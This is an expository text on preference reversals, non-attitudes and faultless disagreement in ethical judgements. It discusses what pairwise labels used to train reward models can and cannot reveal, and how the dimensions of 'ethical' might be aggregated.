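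Psychologists call it a *preference reversal* when a person orders two options one way under one method of asking and the opposite way under another. They first found it in gambling studies, where people chose one bet over another but then put a higher price on the bet they had rejected.

### Three ways of asking about the same treatments

Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, looked for reversals by asking how "ethical" it was for hospitals with limited budgets to fund various treatment programmes for a fictitious cancer. In each of nine pairs, one programme saved more patients but left them with a symptom such as migraine, eczema or mouth sores, while the other saved fewer but removed the symptom.

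For example, the survival programme might save 50 per cent of patients but leave them with mouth sores, while the comfort programme might save 44 per cent without causing sores. In the *choice* task, people gave an ordinary pairwise label by saying which programme was more ethical to fund. In the *rating* task, they scored each programme from −4 to +4. In the *matching* task, one survival rate was blank, and they filled in the rate that would make the two programmes equally ethical to fund.

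A matching answer implies an ordering. Suppose the blank replaces the 50. Someone who writes 47 thinks three more survivors per hundred make up for the sores, so at the real figure of 50 they should judge the survival programme more ethical. Someone who writes 60 thinks six more survivors are not enough, so they should judge the comfort programme more ethical.

Choice and rating gave similar results, so Lemli and Landy combined them. They left out ties, which people could easily express in ratings but not in choices.

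| Study | People analysed | One way of asking | Another way of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: different people in each task | 149 | Choice or rating: 60% of preferences for survival | Matching: 85% for survival |
| 2: the same people in both tasks | 138 | Choice or rating: 44% for survival | Matching: 59% for survival |
| 3: different people in each format | 126 | Rated one at a time: no difference | Rated side by side: survival higher |

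(The paper's abstract gives 500 participants, but these samples add up to 413.) In Study 1, matching raised the vote for survival by 25 points without changing which programme had the majority. In Study 2, the majority changed, although both percentages are only a little over two standard errors from an even split.

Study 2 also tracked individual students, who matched in one session and chose or rated in another, at least 13 days apart. On average, about 29 per cent moved towards survival when they matched, as Lemli and Landy had predicted, and 16 per cent moved the other way. (These averages leave out mouth sores, for which the published percentages add up to 111.) Wavering alone would produce equal movement in both directions, so the change of task must account for the gap of about 12 points. The remaining switches could be noise or could come from people whom the task affected in the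 opposite way. Having students repeat the same task would have helped to separate these two explanations, but none did.

The total amount of switching is perhaps more striking than the gap. About 45 per cent of answers changed sides between tasks, close to the roughly 51 per cent expected if each student's two answers were unrelated. A student's choice was therefore a very poor guide to the ordering the same student implied by matching. By comparison, raters in the kidney study contradicted their own earlier answers to an evenly split pair only about a fifth of the time.

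Some of this may be confusion. Students who scored lower on a short reasoning test, which included the bat-and-ball puzzle, made more of the predicted reversals (correlation −0.25). Lemli and Landy suggest that careful thinkers have more coherent moral beliefs, but they are also more likely to understand what the blank is for. The material was hard for many people. In Study 1, 102 of 251 online participants failed a warm-up question in which one programme was better in both respects, and Lemli and Landy excluded them.

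### Side by side or one at a time

In Study 3 everyone gave ratings. Some people saw two programmes on each page (*joint evaluation*) and others saw one (*sequential evaluation*). For the eczema pair, people who saw the programmes together gave the survival programme 6.73 on a nine-point scale and the comfort programme 5.27. People who saw them one at a time gave 5.88 and 5.86.

Lemli and Landy had predicted a full reversal, with the second group favouring comfort, but that group showed no preference. Its members may also have been answering a slightly different question. Someone who sees a single programme may rate whether it meets their cut-off for "clearly ethical", and two programmes can meet it equally well even if the rater thinks one is better.

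The choice of material probably also made these effects larger than they would be for treatments picked at random. Lemli and Landy used pretests to choose symptoms that led people to favour comfort when they saw programmes one at a time, and survival rates that led people to favour survival when they saw programmes together.

*Moral preference reversals* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2024), which covers six studies and 719 people, reports a full reversal in how people ordered two acts. One was killing one person directly to save many, and the other was killing one person indirectly to save a few. People who rated the acts separately thought the direct killing was worse, while people who rated them together thought it was better. People also put the direct killing ahead more often in a matching task than when they chose between the acts or rated them.

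Judging two cases together may also create disagreement between raters that separate questions would not have shown. *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right* (Barak-Corren, Bazerman and colleagues, 2017) used two cases in which someone can flip a switch that saves a group of people from a runaway train but kills one person. In one case the switch diverts the train towards a bystander, and in the other it drops a person from a footbridge into the train's path. When people judge the cases separately, most accept the diversion and reject the drop. When participants judged them together, some accepted both acts because more people would live, and others rejected both because each involves killing someone.

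A third option can also change the order of the first two. *Ethical choice reversals* (2024) reports attraction effects in ethical choices, in which people choosing between A and B become more likely to choose A when they also see an option that is plainly worse than A but not plainly worse than B. This is a problem for the three-way choices that Chidambaram and colleagues used to recover raters' weights, because their method assumes that a third option doesn't change the scores of the other two.

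### Why the form of the question matters

The usual explanation for differences between choice and matching is *prominence*. People who choose tend to pick the option that is better on the attribute they consider more important, whereas people who match have to trade one attribute against the other. In studies of shopping, the more important attribute is typically quality and the other is price. In cancer treatment, it is less clear which attribute is prominent. The explanation fits these results only if it is relief from suffering, and Lemli and Landy concede that one could argue for survival instead.

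The usual explanation for the difference between joint and sequential evaluation is *evaluability*. Mouth sores sound bad on their own, but few people know whether 46 per cent is a good survival rate for an unfamiliar cancer until they see another rate beside it. This may explain Study 3, but not Studies 1 and 2, where people could always see both programmes.

To explain all three studies, Lemli and Landy suggest that people use simple shortcuts when they choose, rate or see options one at a time, and weigh attributes against each other when they match or see options together. But people in Studies 1 and 2 saw the options together even when they chose or rated. The results look more like a gradient, with survival counting least when people see one programme at a time, more when they see two, and most when they have to supply a survival rate themselves.

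Survival was always given as a number and suffering as a description, so matching may simply make people pay attention to numbers. Vazquez, Lemli and colleagues (2026), in *Noticing negligence or noticing numbers?*, tested this by switching which attribute had the number. They asked participants how much punishment negligent acts deserved, and described a driver either as extremely drunk or as having drunk eight beers. The results were mixed, but the most consistent finding for matching was that participants followed whichever attribute was numerical. When choosing, they mostly went by the resulting harm, and when rating, they gave more weight to how negligent the person had been. Choice and rating can therefore differ, even though they agreed in the cancer studies.

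### Do the tasks measure the same thing?

Some researchers think these are not real reversals because the tasks measure different things. A shopper can consistently think one jacket is worth more money and still prefer to own the other. If matching measures worth and choice measures liking, the shopper hasn't changed their mind.

Lemli and Landy reply that judgements of ethicality leave less room for this. Lives saved have no standard price, and all three tasks ask which programme is more ethical to fund. Someone who says the survival programme would need to save 60 per cent to be as ethical as the other is committed to thinking it is less ethical at 50 per cent, so they contradict themselves if they then choose it as more ethical.

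The reply works well for choice and matching, where the contradiction is logical, but less well for joint and sequential evaluation, where seeing a second option can give the rater morally relevant information. Funding a programme that saves 44 per cent may seem admirable until the rater learns that the same money could save 50 per cent. A rater who then lowers their rating may be responding to that information rather than contradicting themselves.

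Even when people do contradict themselves, it is hard to say which answer to trust. Lemli and Landy point out that either no true preference exists apart from the task, or there is no way of knowing which task reveals it. They lean towards the view that people construct at least some moral preferences on the spot, from whatever the question brings to mind. A ranking built from pairwise labels therefore describes how raters choose between two options side by side, and the same raters might have produced a different order by matching.

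People who construct an answer can still start from values they already hold. The students presumably all thought that saving lives was good and that suffering was bad, but many of them may not have had a fixed rate for trading one off against the other.

### Priorities that one pair cannot show

Flanigan and Si give a mathematical model of such a person. The person has several *priorities*, each with its own weight and authority, instead of a single ordering. The priorities order *decision rules*, which specify what to do in every possible case. Flanigan and Si prove that their model reduces to the Bradley–Terry model when every priority can be judged one case at a time and nobody is ever undecided.

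In their trolley example, a decision rule specifies which of two groups a runaway trolley should spare in every possible accident. A rater might want to spare the larger group (size), spare relatives (family), and prevent any section of the population from suffering more than its share of the harm (proportionality). The rater can apply size and family to a single accident, but proportionality depends on what happens in the other accidents.

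Suppose there are only two possible accidents, equally likely, and each puts a northerner on one track and a southerner on the other. The rater wants the two regions to share the harm equally, so the rule should spare the northerner in one accident and the southerner in the other. Whom it should spare in the first accident therefore depends on whom it spares in the second. When someone asks about the first accident alone, the rater has equally strong reasons for both answers.

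Flanigan and Si prove that pairwise labels cannot reveal a priority whose reasons cancel like this in every case. Whether a rater gave it no weight or almost all the weight, the labels would differ only in the amount of noise, however many pairs the rater judged. The proof assumes that the rater gives equal consideration to every way the rule might treat the other cases. A rater who already knew that southerners had suffered most of the harm would not do that, so describing the other cases might make the priority show in the labels.

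The resulting error can be large. In one of their examples, a rule has to distribute two goods between the rater's relative and a stranger. Suppose the rater gives equality a weight of 0.9 and family a weight of 0.1. Only family affects the labels, so a model fitted to them gives both goods to the relative. That rule scores 0.10 by the rater's weights, while giving one good to each person scores 0.95.

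If the reasons almost cancel, the model can infer the wrong priority instead of none. For example, a rater who wants one person to get 51 per cent of the benefit and another to get 49 per cent leans slightly towards the first person in each case. A Bradley–Terry model can fit those labels perfectly by treating the rater as someone who favours the first person, and the best rule for such a rater gives that person everything.

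These results concern hypothetical raters and don't show how many real people have such priorities. But someone asked which of two patients should get a kidney might reasonably want to know who received the last ten kidneys.

### What a forced choice hides

Priorities that do apply to single cases can still conflict. Flanigan and Si add up the weights of the priorities on each side separately. If the combined total is too small, the rater is indifferent. If the total is large but the two sums are close, the rater is conflicted. Otherwise the rater has a clear preference.

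Suppose a rater gives size a weight of 0.5, family 0.4 and avoiding waste 0.1, and each priority counts in full whenever it applies. Suppose also that the rater is indifferent when the total is below 0.25, and conflicted when the difference is less than a quarter of the total.

| What to spare | For the first | For the second | Total | Difference | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 strangers or one stranger | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Clear preference |
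| 1,000 strangers or the rater's mother | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Conflict |
| An old sandwich or a plastic bag | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Indifference |

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two options' scores, so it gives the thousand strangers the same chance of being chosen over the rater's mother as it gives the sandwich over the plastic bag.

Flanigan and Si used simulations to measure how much harm this does. Their simulated raters compared candidates who differed in five features, and a program chose informative questions to try to learn each rater's weights. When a rater was undecided but had to answer, it followed one of three habits. The losses below are shares of the value at stake in decisions based on the learned weights.

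| How the rater settles an undecided pair | Average loss | Worst loss on one decision |
|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows the most important feature that separates the two | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the candidate more like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

Forced answers therefore did little damage on average but could do a lot in a particular case. The third habit was the worst because it consistently shifted the weights towards the rater's own characteristics, while coin flips shifted them in no particular direction.

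In other simulations, raters could report that they were undecided. With a moderate amount of indecision and 100 questions, the error in the learned weights was 0.014 out of a maximum of 2. It was 0.16 when raters had to choose, even though the program was given an exact description of how they would settle undecided pairs. It was 0.34 when the program discarded the pairs they couldn't decide. Reports of indecision help because they show that the two sides are nearly equal, which narrows down the weights more than learning which side is larger. Forced choice did better only when indecision was extremely common.

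Raters didn't need to say whether they were indifferent or conflicted, since one button for both worked almost as well as two.

Flanigan and Si acknowledge that their simulated raters report indecision accurately, and that real people might press the button to save effort. The advantage may also be smaller when a program doesn't choose the questions.

Their human evidence is limited. They went back to interviews in which 20 people talked through three kidney decisions each, and looked for signs of indecision such as going back and forth or expressing discomfort. They found at least one sign in 18 people, eight of whom showed signs in two or more decisions. One participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." But they also counted hedging and self-correction, which are common when people think aloud, so 18 is probably an overestimate of how many were really conflicted.

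### A weak preference or none

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some labels record no prior preferences, not even conflicting ones. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the use of reward models to train language models.) They draw on survey research from the 1960s onwards, which found that people often answer questions they have no opinion on, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Political scientists call these answers *non-attitudes*.

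Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from three other kinds of response. Constructed preferences contain some information about what a person cares about, while measurement artefacts include answers from someone who misread the task. The third kind is genuine preferences, which may be weak, as when someone picks A over B in 75 per cent of contexts. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training a model on a weak preference can be reasonable, but they object to training one on a non-attitude in the same way, because there is no underlying preference for the model to learn.

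Ghafouri and colleagues studied ratings from 0 to 100, rather than pairwise labels, in PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers found 44 cases in which an annotator's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, and they classed 25 of them as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. These figures don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the 44 cases were selected for being inconsistent. The classification also relied partly on the researchers' own view of whether the content gave anyone a reason to have a preference, so they would have classed an unusual but real opinion about greetings as a non-attitude.

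In a second dataset, PluriHarms, annotators rated how harmful requests were. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a similar request in different words. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of requests. The more consistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. This might mean that unstable answers make content look safer than people think it is. But annotators who rate nearly everything close to 100 have little room to be inconsistent, so the scale may produce part of the difference.

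Asking a rater to label the same pair twice hardly distinguishes a weak preference from none. A rater who picks A 75 per cent of the time gives the same answer twice in 62.5 per cent of cases, and a rater who picks at random does so in 50 per cent. Asking 20 times distinguishes them much better, because the first rater picks A about 15 times, whereas a random rater picks either option 15 or more times in only about 4 per cent of runs.

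The repeated questions also have to vary the order of the options and the wording. If a rater tends to choose whichever option is on the left of the screen, or whichever is described with a particular phrase, that tendency isn't a preference for the option itself.

Repeating a question can't by itself distinguish raters who are torn from raters with no view, but changing the options can help. Suppose a rater chooses each of two patients half the time, and researchers then add ten years to the extra life one patient would gain. A large enough improvement should lead the rater to choose that patient more often if they were weighing the two against each other, but they should keep splitting their choices evenly if they were picking at random. In Boerstler and colleagues' kidney data, the same people who wavered on the controversial pairs almost never wavered on the easy ones, which suggests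 that most of them were doing some weighing.

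## Can two raters disagree about which is more ethical without either being wrong?

Two raters can each weigh the options carefully and answer consistently, yet still disagree. Suppose Ana thinks it is more ethical to report a friend who cheated in an exam than to keep quiet, and Ben thinks the opposite. Whether one of them has made a mistake depends on what kind of comparative "more ethical" is.

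People may put the cut-off for "tall" in different places, but if two people disagree about whether Carla is taller than David, one of them is wrong, and a tape measure will show which. They can also disagree about whether the chilli is tastier than the soup, but no measurement of the two dishes will settle that.

Philosophers call a disagreement in which neither side seems wrong a *faultless disagreement*. Karczewska (2017), in *Evaluative Adjectives*, says such cases produce two conflicting intuitions, that the speakers really disagree and that neither has made a mistake. A comparative has *ordering subjectivity* if disagreements about which of two things ranks higher seem faultless. "Tastier" has it and "taller" does not, but it is less clear whether "more ethical" does.

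### Fact or opinion?

In *Multidimensionality, Subjectivity and Scales*, Solt (2018) surveyed 91 native English speakers because intuitions about many comparatives are shaky. They read short dialogues in which one speaker said that x was more F than y and the other denied it. For example, one speaker says that Tommy's shirt is dirtier than his little brother Billy's, and the other says that Billy's is dirtier. Participants had to say whether one speaker must be wrong or the question was a matter of opinion.

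The instructions gave examples of two kinds of disagreement. If one person says that Rosa was born in July and another says April, they can't both be right. If they disagree about whether Susan looks like her sister, there is no right or wrong answer.

Solt tested 35 adjectives, which fell into three groups:

| Group | Comparatives | Participants' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | taller, shorter, older, newer, more expensive, fuller, emptier | Almost always "only one can be right" |
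| Mixed | straighter, more curved, wetter, drier, rougher, smoother, cleaner, dirtier, saltier, sharper, duller, darker, lighter, harder, softer | Both answers |
| Subjective | better, worse, more beautiful, prettier, uglier, tastier, more fun, easier, more interesting, more boring, more intelligent, happier, sadder | Almost always "a matter of opinion" |

The main finding was the size of the mixed group. Within it, answers leaned towards fact for "straighter" and towards opinion for "dirtier" and "saltier". The exact position of each adjective is uncertain because most appeared in a single dialogue that only 20 to 25 people judged. With so few people, a share near one half has a standard error of ten or eleven percentage points.

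As with Thurstone's vote shares, the mixed results could reflect either lasting differences between participants or each participant's own uncertainty. Nobody judged the same dialogue twice, so we can't tell which.

None of the 35 adjectives was a moral one. "Better" and "worse" were among them, but the dialogues compared bikes and essays. Solt included some moral judgements as filler items, classed in advance as differences of opinion, but she reports results only for the 35 adjectives. Grouping "more ethical" with "better" and "tastier" is therefore an inference, and it may not hold, because people might well think that there is a right answer about cheating but not about bikes.

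### Why an order can be a matter of opinion

According to Solt, ordering subjectivity has two sources. One is *multidimensionality*, meaning that an adjective depends on several respects at once. Suppose one shirt is clean except for a grass stain on the sleeve, and another is slightly dingy all over. In Solt's simplified formula, a shirt's dirtiness is a weighted sum of the amounts of each kind of dirt, divided by the shirt's size. Anyone can measure the amounts and the size, but the meaning of "dirty" doesn't fix the weights.

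This kind of subjectivity doesn't require two people. One person may say that it depends, and order the two shirts one way for a job interview and the other way for gardening. Once the purpose sets the weights, there is a fact about which shirt is dirtier. This helps explain why "dirtier" got both answers.

The other source is *dependence on a judge*. Words like "tasty", "beautiful" and "good" report how someone experiences or evaluates a thing, so their meaning involves a person as well as the thing. If someone says one shirt is dirtier than another, we can ask, "In what respect?" If someone says a Picasso is more beautiful than a Miró, it is more natural to ask, "What makes you say that?" The colours and lines are reasons for the judgement, but they don't add up to beauty as stains add up to dirtiness. Solt compares this with a point from the philosopher R. M. Hare. A good strawberry may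 be large, red and juicy, but "good" doesn't mean "large, red and juicy", because to call a strawberry good is to commend it.

If Ana and Ben disagree only because Ana gives honesty more weight and Ben gives loyalty more, a researcher could specify the weights, and they should then agree. If "more ethical" also depends on the judge, they could both apply those weights correctly and still disagree. "More ethical" probably depends on both the weights and the judge. It makes sense to ask in what respect reporting a friend is more ethical, but calling an act more ethical also expresses approval of it, and Solt classes value judgements such as "good" and "bad" as judge-dependent.

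Solt's explanation of the objective group also shows why a numerical scale doesn't make an order objective. Heights add up when one thing stands on another, and fullness is one volume divided by another, so the numbers follow an order that is the same for every speaker. Thurstone's scale gave each crime a number, but students with different views would have produced different numbers and perhaps a different order. IQ tests give people numbers too, yet Solt's participants still treated "more intelligent" as a matter of opinion.

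### What people "find" and what they "consider"

In *Two Kinds of Subjectivity*, Kennedy (2012) draws a related distinction between disagreements over a cut-off and disagreements over how to assess a quality. Both can seem faultless, but only the second kind can be described naturally with the verb "find". "Anna finds the tripe tastier than the haggis" sounds normal, but "Anna finds Carla taller than David" sounds odd. For cut-offs, English speakers use "consider", as in "Anna considers Carla tall".

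Some comparatives can express either a measurement or an assessment. In Kennedy's example, the flight from Chicago to Hong Kong takes 15 hours and 40 minutes, and the flight to Tokyo takes 13 hours and 5 minutes. Someone who says the Tokyo flight is longer is wrong about the time, but they might still *find* it longer, perhaps because they fly economy to Tokyo and first class to Hong Kong.

"Find" also makes clear whose assessment it is. People can say that some cat food is tasty because the cat ate it all, but "Anna finds the cat food tasty" implies that she has tried it. Similarly, a rater who is asked "Which is more ethical?" could report what most people think, or the answer they expect the researcher to want. Asking "Which do you find more ethical?" would request their own judgement more clearly.

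Ordinary speakers draw the line less sharply than these examples suggest. In the talk *Multidimensionality, subjectivity and scales*, Solt (2015) reported a pilot study in which about two dozen people rated sentences from 1 (completely acceptable) to 7 (completely unacceptable). "I find x better than y" averaged 1.79, as did the version with "tastier". The version with "taller" averaged 2.54, worse but still well on the acceptable side. The fact that an adjective sounds fine with "find" is therefore only weak evidence that it is subjective.

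### The evidence on moral adjectives

Faroldi and Soria Ruiz applied tests of this kind to moral words, using their own judgements of which sentences sound right. They think it coherent to say that animal testing is not ethical, but is more ethical for scientific purposes than for cosmetic ones. Calling something "more ethical" therefore doesn't imply that it is ethical, just as calling someone "taller" doesn't imply that they are tall. Negative words may work differently, since calling one prank more despicable than another suggests that both are despicable. A researcher who asked raters which of two acts was more despicable would then be hinting that both were bad.

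They also conclude that moral adjectives are multidimensional. A person can be virtuous in some respects and not in others, and "perfectly ethical" seems to mean ethical in every respect.

Another of their arguments concerns what kind of scale moral adjectives could have. Weights and heights have a true zero and can be added, so it makes sense to say that one thing is twice as heavy as another. Cruelty can't always be added in this way. Making someone run in the heat may be cruel, and so may making them run in the rain, but the rain may make the heat more bearable, so doing both at once need not be twice as cruel and might not be cruel at all. This isn't a problem for the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only differences between scores. The model would have a more serious problem if moral value ordered acts only partially, as they think plausible, because it ranks every option against every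 other.

Corpus studies search large collections of text to see what people actually say. Feyen, Mari and Portner (2023) knew of only one corpus study of moral adjectives, by Isidora Stojanovic and Louise McNally, when they wrote *Pragmatic Annotation of Articles Related to Police Brutality*. *The presumption of Realism*, a philosophical article on whether ordinary speech treats morality as factual, reports that moral adjectives did occur with "find" in that study, but less often than taste adjectives did. The moral ones were about three times as likely to occur with "consider".

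This could mean that people treat moral claims as more factual than claims about taste, since "consider" can introduce a claim about a matter of fact, as in "Trump supporters consider the election stolen". But "consider" is also the verb Kennedy associates with cut-offs, so the pattern might arise because people often argue about whether an act is bad enough to count as immoral. In that case, the pattern would be weak evidence about "more immoral".

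*The presumption of Realism* argues that English hides how subjective moral talk is, because "think" covers both factual beliefs and personal assessments. Some languages have separate verbs. Swedish uses *tycka* for assessments, and the verb sounds wrong with a plain fact such as what day it is. When translators subtitled English film and television lines that combined "think" with "immoral", they used *tycka* in 11 of 15 Swedish versions. In 40 French versions, they used *trouver* ("find") 14 times, *penser* ("think") 12 times, and other constructions 14 times.

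The figures for "ethical" itself are less favourable to the argument. Of 20 French translations, three used *trouver* and six used *penser*, while three of five Swedish ones used *tycka*. These samples are too small to show much about "ethical", and they again concern its plain form rather than the comparative.

### Do people think moral disagreements have a right answer?

The philosopher Crispin Wright cites work by Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley as evidence that people ordinarily take morality to be objective. In a 2008 study, Goodwin and Darley had participants classify moral claims as true, false, or an opinion or attitude. Theriault and Young (2018) object that a forced classification can make the boundaries between morals, facts and preferences look sharper than they are. In their own experiment, participants rated separately how far each claim was "about facts" and how far it was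 "about preferences", so a claim could score highly on both.

The same objection applies to Solt's dialogues. Solt offers only two answers, so participants cannot say that it is partly a matter of fact and partly a matter of opinion whether Ana or Ben is right. "Opinion" is also ambiguous. *The presumption of Realism* points out that a historian can say, "In my opinion, King Arthur never existed", although his existence is a matter of fact. Solt guarded against this ambiguity by explaining in the instructions that a matter of opinion has no right or wrong answer, and a study of moral comparisons would need to do the same.

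Such a study would also need many different pairs of acts. Kaiser and Rudin (2021) found that people's judgements of faultlessness depend on who the speakers are and on the participants' own attitudes to the subject, as well as on the words used. If one rater says that murder is worse than arriving late and another denies it, hardly anyone will think the disagreement faultless. More people might think so if the raters disagreed about whether reporting a cheating friend is more ethical than keeping quiet. People may treat "more ethical" as factual for some pairs and as a matter of opinion for others, and an average over all pairs would hide that difference.

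### Four readings of a split label

What people believe about moral disagreements doesn't settle whether anyone is wrong. Wright's "Simple Deduction" seems to show that faultless disagreement, where neither side is wrong, is impossible. Suppose Ana accepts that reporting the friend is more ethical, Ben denies it, and neither is mistaken. If the claim is true, Ben is mistaken, which contradicts the assumption. So the claim is not true. But then Ana is mistaken, which also contradicts the assumption.

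Philosophers have given at least four accounts of this kind of disagreement. Suppose 60 of 100 raters agree with Ana and 40 with Ben, and each would give the same answer if asked again. These labels fit all four accounts equally well, but their average means something different under each.

**One of them is mistaken.** *Moral realists* think there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks, so they can accept the Simple Deduction. Their best argument is that this fits how people behave. Ana and Ben give each other reasons, worry they might be wrong, and may later say they used to be wrong. People don't usually do this when they disagree about chilli and soup. Many philosophers therefore treat realism as the default view, which its opponents have to argue against.

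The main objection is that people can agree about everything else and still disagree about morality. Ana and Ben may both know exactly what the friend did and what will happen if someone reports it, and they have no way to measure which of them is wrong. Realists can reply that some facts are hard to discover. *The presumption of Realism* also uses the evidence from "find" to argue that ordinary speech doesn't favour realism, but it accepts that how people talk can't show whether moral facts exist.

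If realism is right, the labels are evidence about a single correct order, like many people's guesses at the height of a tower. Averaging tends to cancel errors that raters make independently, but not errors that most of them share, so the majority is not always likely to be right. The 60 per cent also doesn't measure how much more ethical reporting is, because it depends partly on raters' mistakes. The philosopher J. L. Mackie, however, argued that people who make moral judgements claim an objectivity that nothing in the world has. If he is right, Ana and Ben are both mistaken, and there is no correct order to estimate.

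**Each is right by their own standard.** *Contextualists* think "more ethical" means something different when different people say it, roughly "more ethical by my standard". *Relativists* think Ana and Ben are talking about the same claim, but whether it is true depends on whose standard we use to assess it. *The Judge-Dependence of Aesthetic and Moral Judgement* (Kölbel 2020) develops an account of this general kind for both beauty and morality. The best argument for these views is that they allow neither rater to be wrong, which is how the disagreement appears. They also explain why "more ethical" resembles "tastier" in the linguistic tests.

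Contextualists have trouble explaining why Ana and Ben disagree at all. In an example of Kennedy's, two diners have different menus without realising it. One says the tripe is next and the other says it isn't. Both are right, but only because each is talking about their own menu, so they don't really disagree. Ana and Ben do seem to disagree, as do two people arguing about whether Beethoven or Mozart was the better composer, an example from Baker's (2014) *The Limits of Faultless Disagreement*.

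Relativists can say that Ana and Ben disagree, because Ben denies exactly what Ana asserts, but they have to answer the Simple Deduction. They can reply that "mistaken" is relative too, so Ben is mistaken by Ana's standard but not by his own. It is then unclear why Ana should call the disagreement faultless. Both views also imply that someone whose standard ranks slavery above paid labour makes no mistake by that standard, which many people find hard to accept.

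On either view, averaging Ana's repeated answers gives a better estimate of Ana's standard, but adding Ben's answers does not. The 60 per cent describes how standards are distributed among the raters, as in a survey where 60 per cent of diners prefer the chilli. A ranking from the pooled labels may not match any individual's standard, and different raters could produce a different ranking without anyone being wrong. A researcher could partly avoid this problem by naming a standard in the question, such as a profession's code of conduct. Raters could then be wrong about what that standard implies, and averaging their answers could help correct those errors.

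**They express opposed attitudes.** *Expressivists* think that when Ana says reporting is more ethical, she is expressing an attitude, such as favouring reporting over silence, rather than describing anything. On this view, Ana and Ben's disagreement is like that of two people who want to go to different restaurants. They are in conflict, but neither has said anything false. The Simple Deduction fails on this view because it depends on the raters having beliefs that the facts make true or false.

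Their best argument is that moral judgements seem to move people to act. If Ana sincerely thinks that reporting is more ethical, we expect her to feel some pull to report. Language offers some support, since someone who calls a soup tasty implies that they have tried it. Soria-Ruiz, in *Expressive inferences & mighty obstacles*, discusses a parallel finding that someone who makes a moral judgement about something implies that they have a practical stance on it. But a realist could explain this too, since people normally care about what they believe to be right.

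The main objection to expressivism is that moral claims also appear in sentences where nobody expresses the attitude. Ben can say, "If reporting is more ethical than keeping quiet, then I should have reported my brother", without favouring reporting. Yet if he later accepts that reporting is more ethical, it follows logically that he should have reported his brother, so the words seem to have the same meaning in both places. This is the *Frege–Geach problem*. Comparatives raise their own version of it. Anyone who says that A is more ethical than B and B is more ethical than C has to accept that A is more ethical than C. Expressivists need to explain why someone who refuses is being illogical rather than just having unusual attitudes.

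If expressivism is right, labels are more like votes than measurements. There is no moral fact for the average to match, so the natural question is whether it is a fair compromise between people who want different things. It then matters who gets a vote. It also matters that labels don't record how strongly raters feel, so 60 mild preferences outweigh 40 passionate ones. Labels from raters who were only guessing what most people think would not belong in the total, because those raters expressed no attitude of their own.

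**They disagree about how to use the word.** Suppose two basketball coaches know that Karl is 190 centimetres tall, but one says he is tall and the other says he isn't. They are probably arguing about how tall a player has to be to count as tall on their team. Philosophers call it *metalinguistic negotiation* when people use a word to argue about how it should apply. Similarly, Ana and Ben may agree that reporting is more honest and that keeping quiet is more loyal, but disagree about whether honesty or loyalty should decide which option counts as "more ethical".

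The best argument for this reading is that it explains why people keep disagreeing after they agree on the facts, and why they care. Calling an act "more ethical" usually counts in favour of doing it, so it matters which acts are called that. The reading also answers the Simple Deduction, because Ana and Ben need not be asserting and denying the same claim, and each may be right by the meaning they propose.

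One objection to this view is that Ana and Ben would probably say they are arguing about what to do, not about a word. If they agreed to call reporting "ethical-1" and keeping quiet "ethical-2", they would still disagree about whether to report the friend. Raters in a labelling study also can't easily negotiate, because they usually work alone and never see each other's answers.

If this reading is right, averaging the labels mixes answers to different questions. Solt notes that London is larger than New York by land area but not by population. If 60 raters had area in mind and 40 had population in mind, 60 per cent of the labels would favour London, and adding raters would only give a more precise estimate of how people understand "larger". Telling raters which sense to use, or asking about area and population separately, would be more useful. Similarly, Ana and Ben could say which act is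 more honest and which is more loyal, but those answers would still have to be combined to judge which is more ethical.

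## Can the dimensions of "ethical" be combined into one ordering?

Suppose a clinic has too few doses of a flu vaccine. In act A, the clinic gives them to the people who would otherwise infect the most others, including some who have ignored all advice to stay at home. In act B, it draws lots. A prevents more harm, but B is fairer.

A *dimension* is one respect, such as harm avoided or fairness, in which options can be more or less ethical. Ana and Ben agree on these scores out of ten:

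| | Harm avoided | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Act A | 8 | 3 |
| Act B | 5 | 7 |

The simplest way to combine the scores is a weighted average. If harm avoided has weight w and fairness has weight 1 − w, then A gets 8w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 5w, and B gets 5w + 7(1 − w) = 7 − 2w. A ranks higher only if w is more than 4/7, or about 0.57.

Ana gives harm avoidance a weight of 0.50, so she scores A at 5.5 and B at 6.0. Ben gives it 0.65, so he scores A at 6.25 and B at 5.7. They will disagree about this pair every time, although both see the same facts and neither is careless. They will agree about many other pairs. When one act avoids more harm and the other is fairer, they disagree only if the lead on fairness is between 1 and about 1.86 times the lead on harm avoided. For A and B, it is 4/3 times as large.

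### Aggregation as part of the meaning

In *Multidimensional Adjectives*, D'Ambrosio and Hedden treat this combining step as part of the meaning of words like "healthy", "athletic" and "good". On their account, the context supplies the dimensions that matter and an ordering of the options on each. For "athletic", the dimensions might be speed, agility and endurance. A rule called an *aggregation function* then combines those orderings, or scores that represent them, into one overall ordering.

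"A is at least as ethical as B" is then true relative to a function if the function ranks A at least as high as B. "A is ethical" also requires a cut-off in that ranking.

Ana's average is one aggregation function and Ben's is another. The context rules out some functions, such as one that ignores harm when the subject is vaccines, and the rest are *admissible*. A comparison is determinately true if it is true on every admissible function and determinately false if it is false on every one. If Ana's and Ben's functions are both admissible, "A is more ethical than B" is neither determinately true nor determinately false.

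An older approach derives "healthier" from "healthy". On this approach, x is at least as healthy as y if every reasonable cutoff for "healthy" that includes y also includes x. In the clinic case, a cutoff for "ethical" that stresses harm could include only A, and one that stresses fairness could include only B, so neither act would be at least as ethical as the other. D'Ambrosio and Hedden object that this approach never allows a comparison to be vague.

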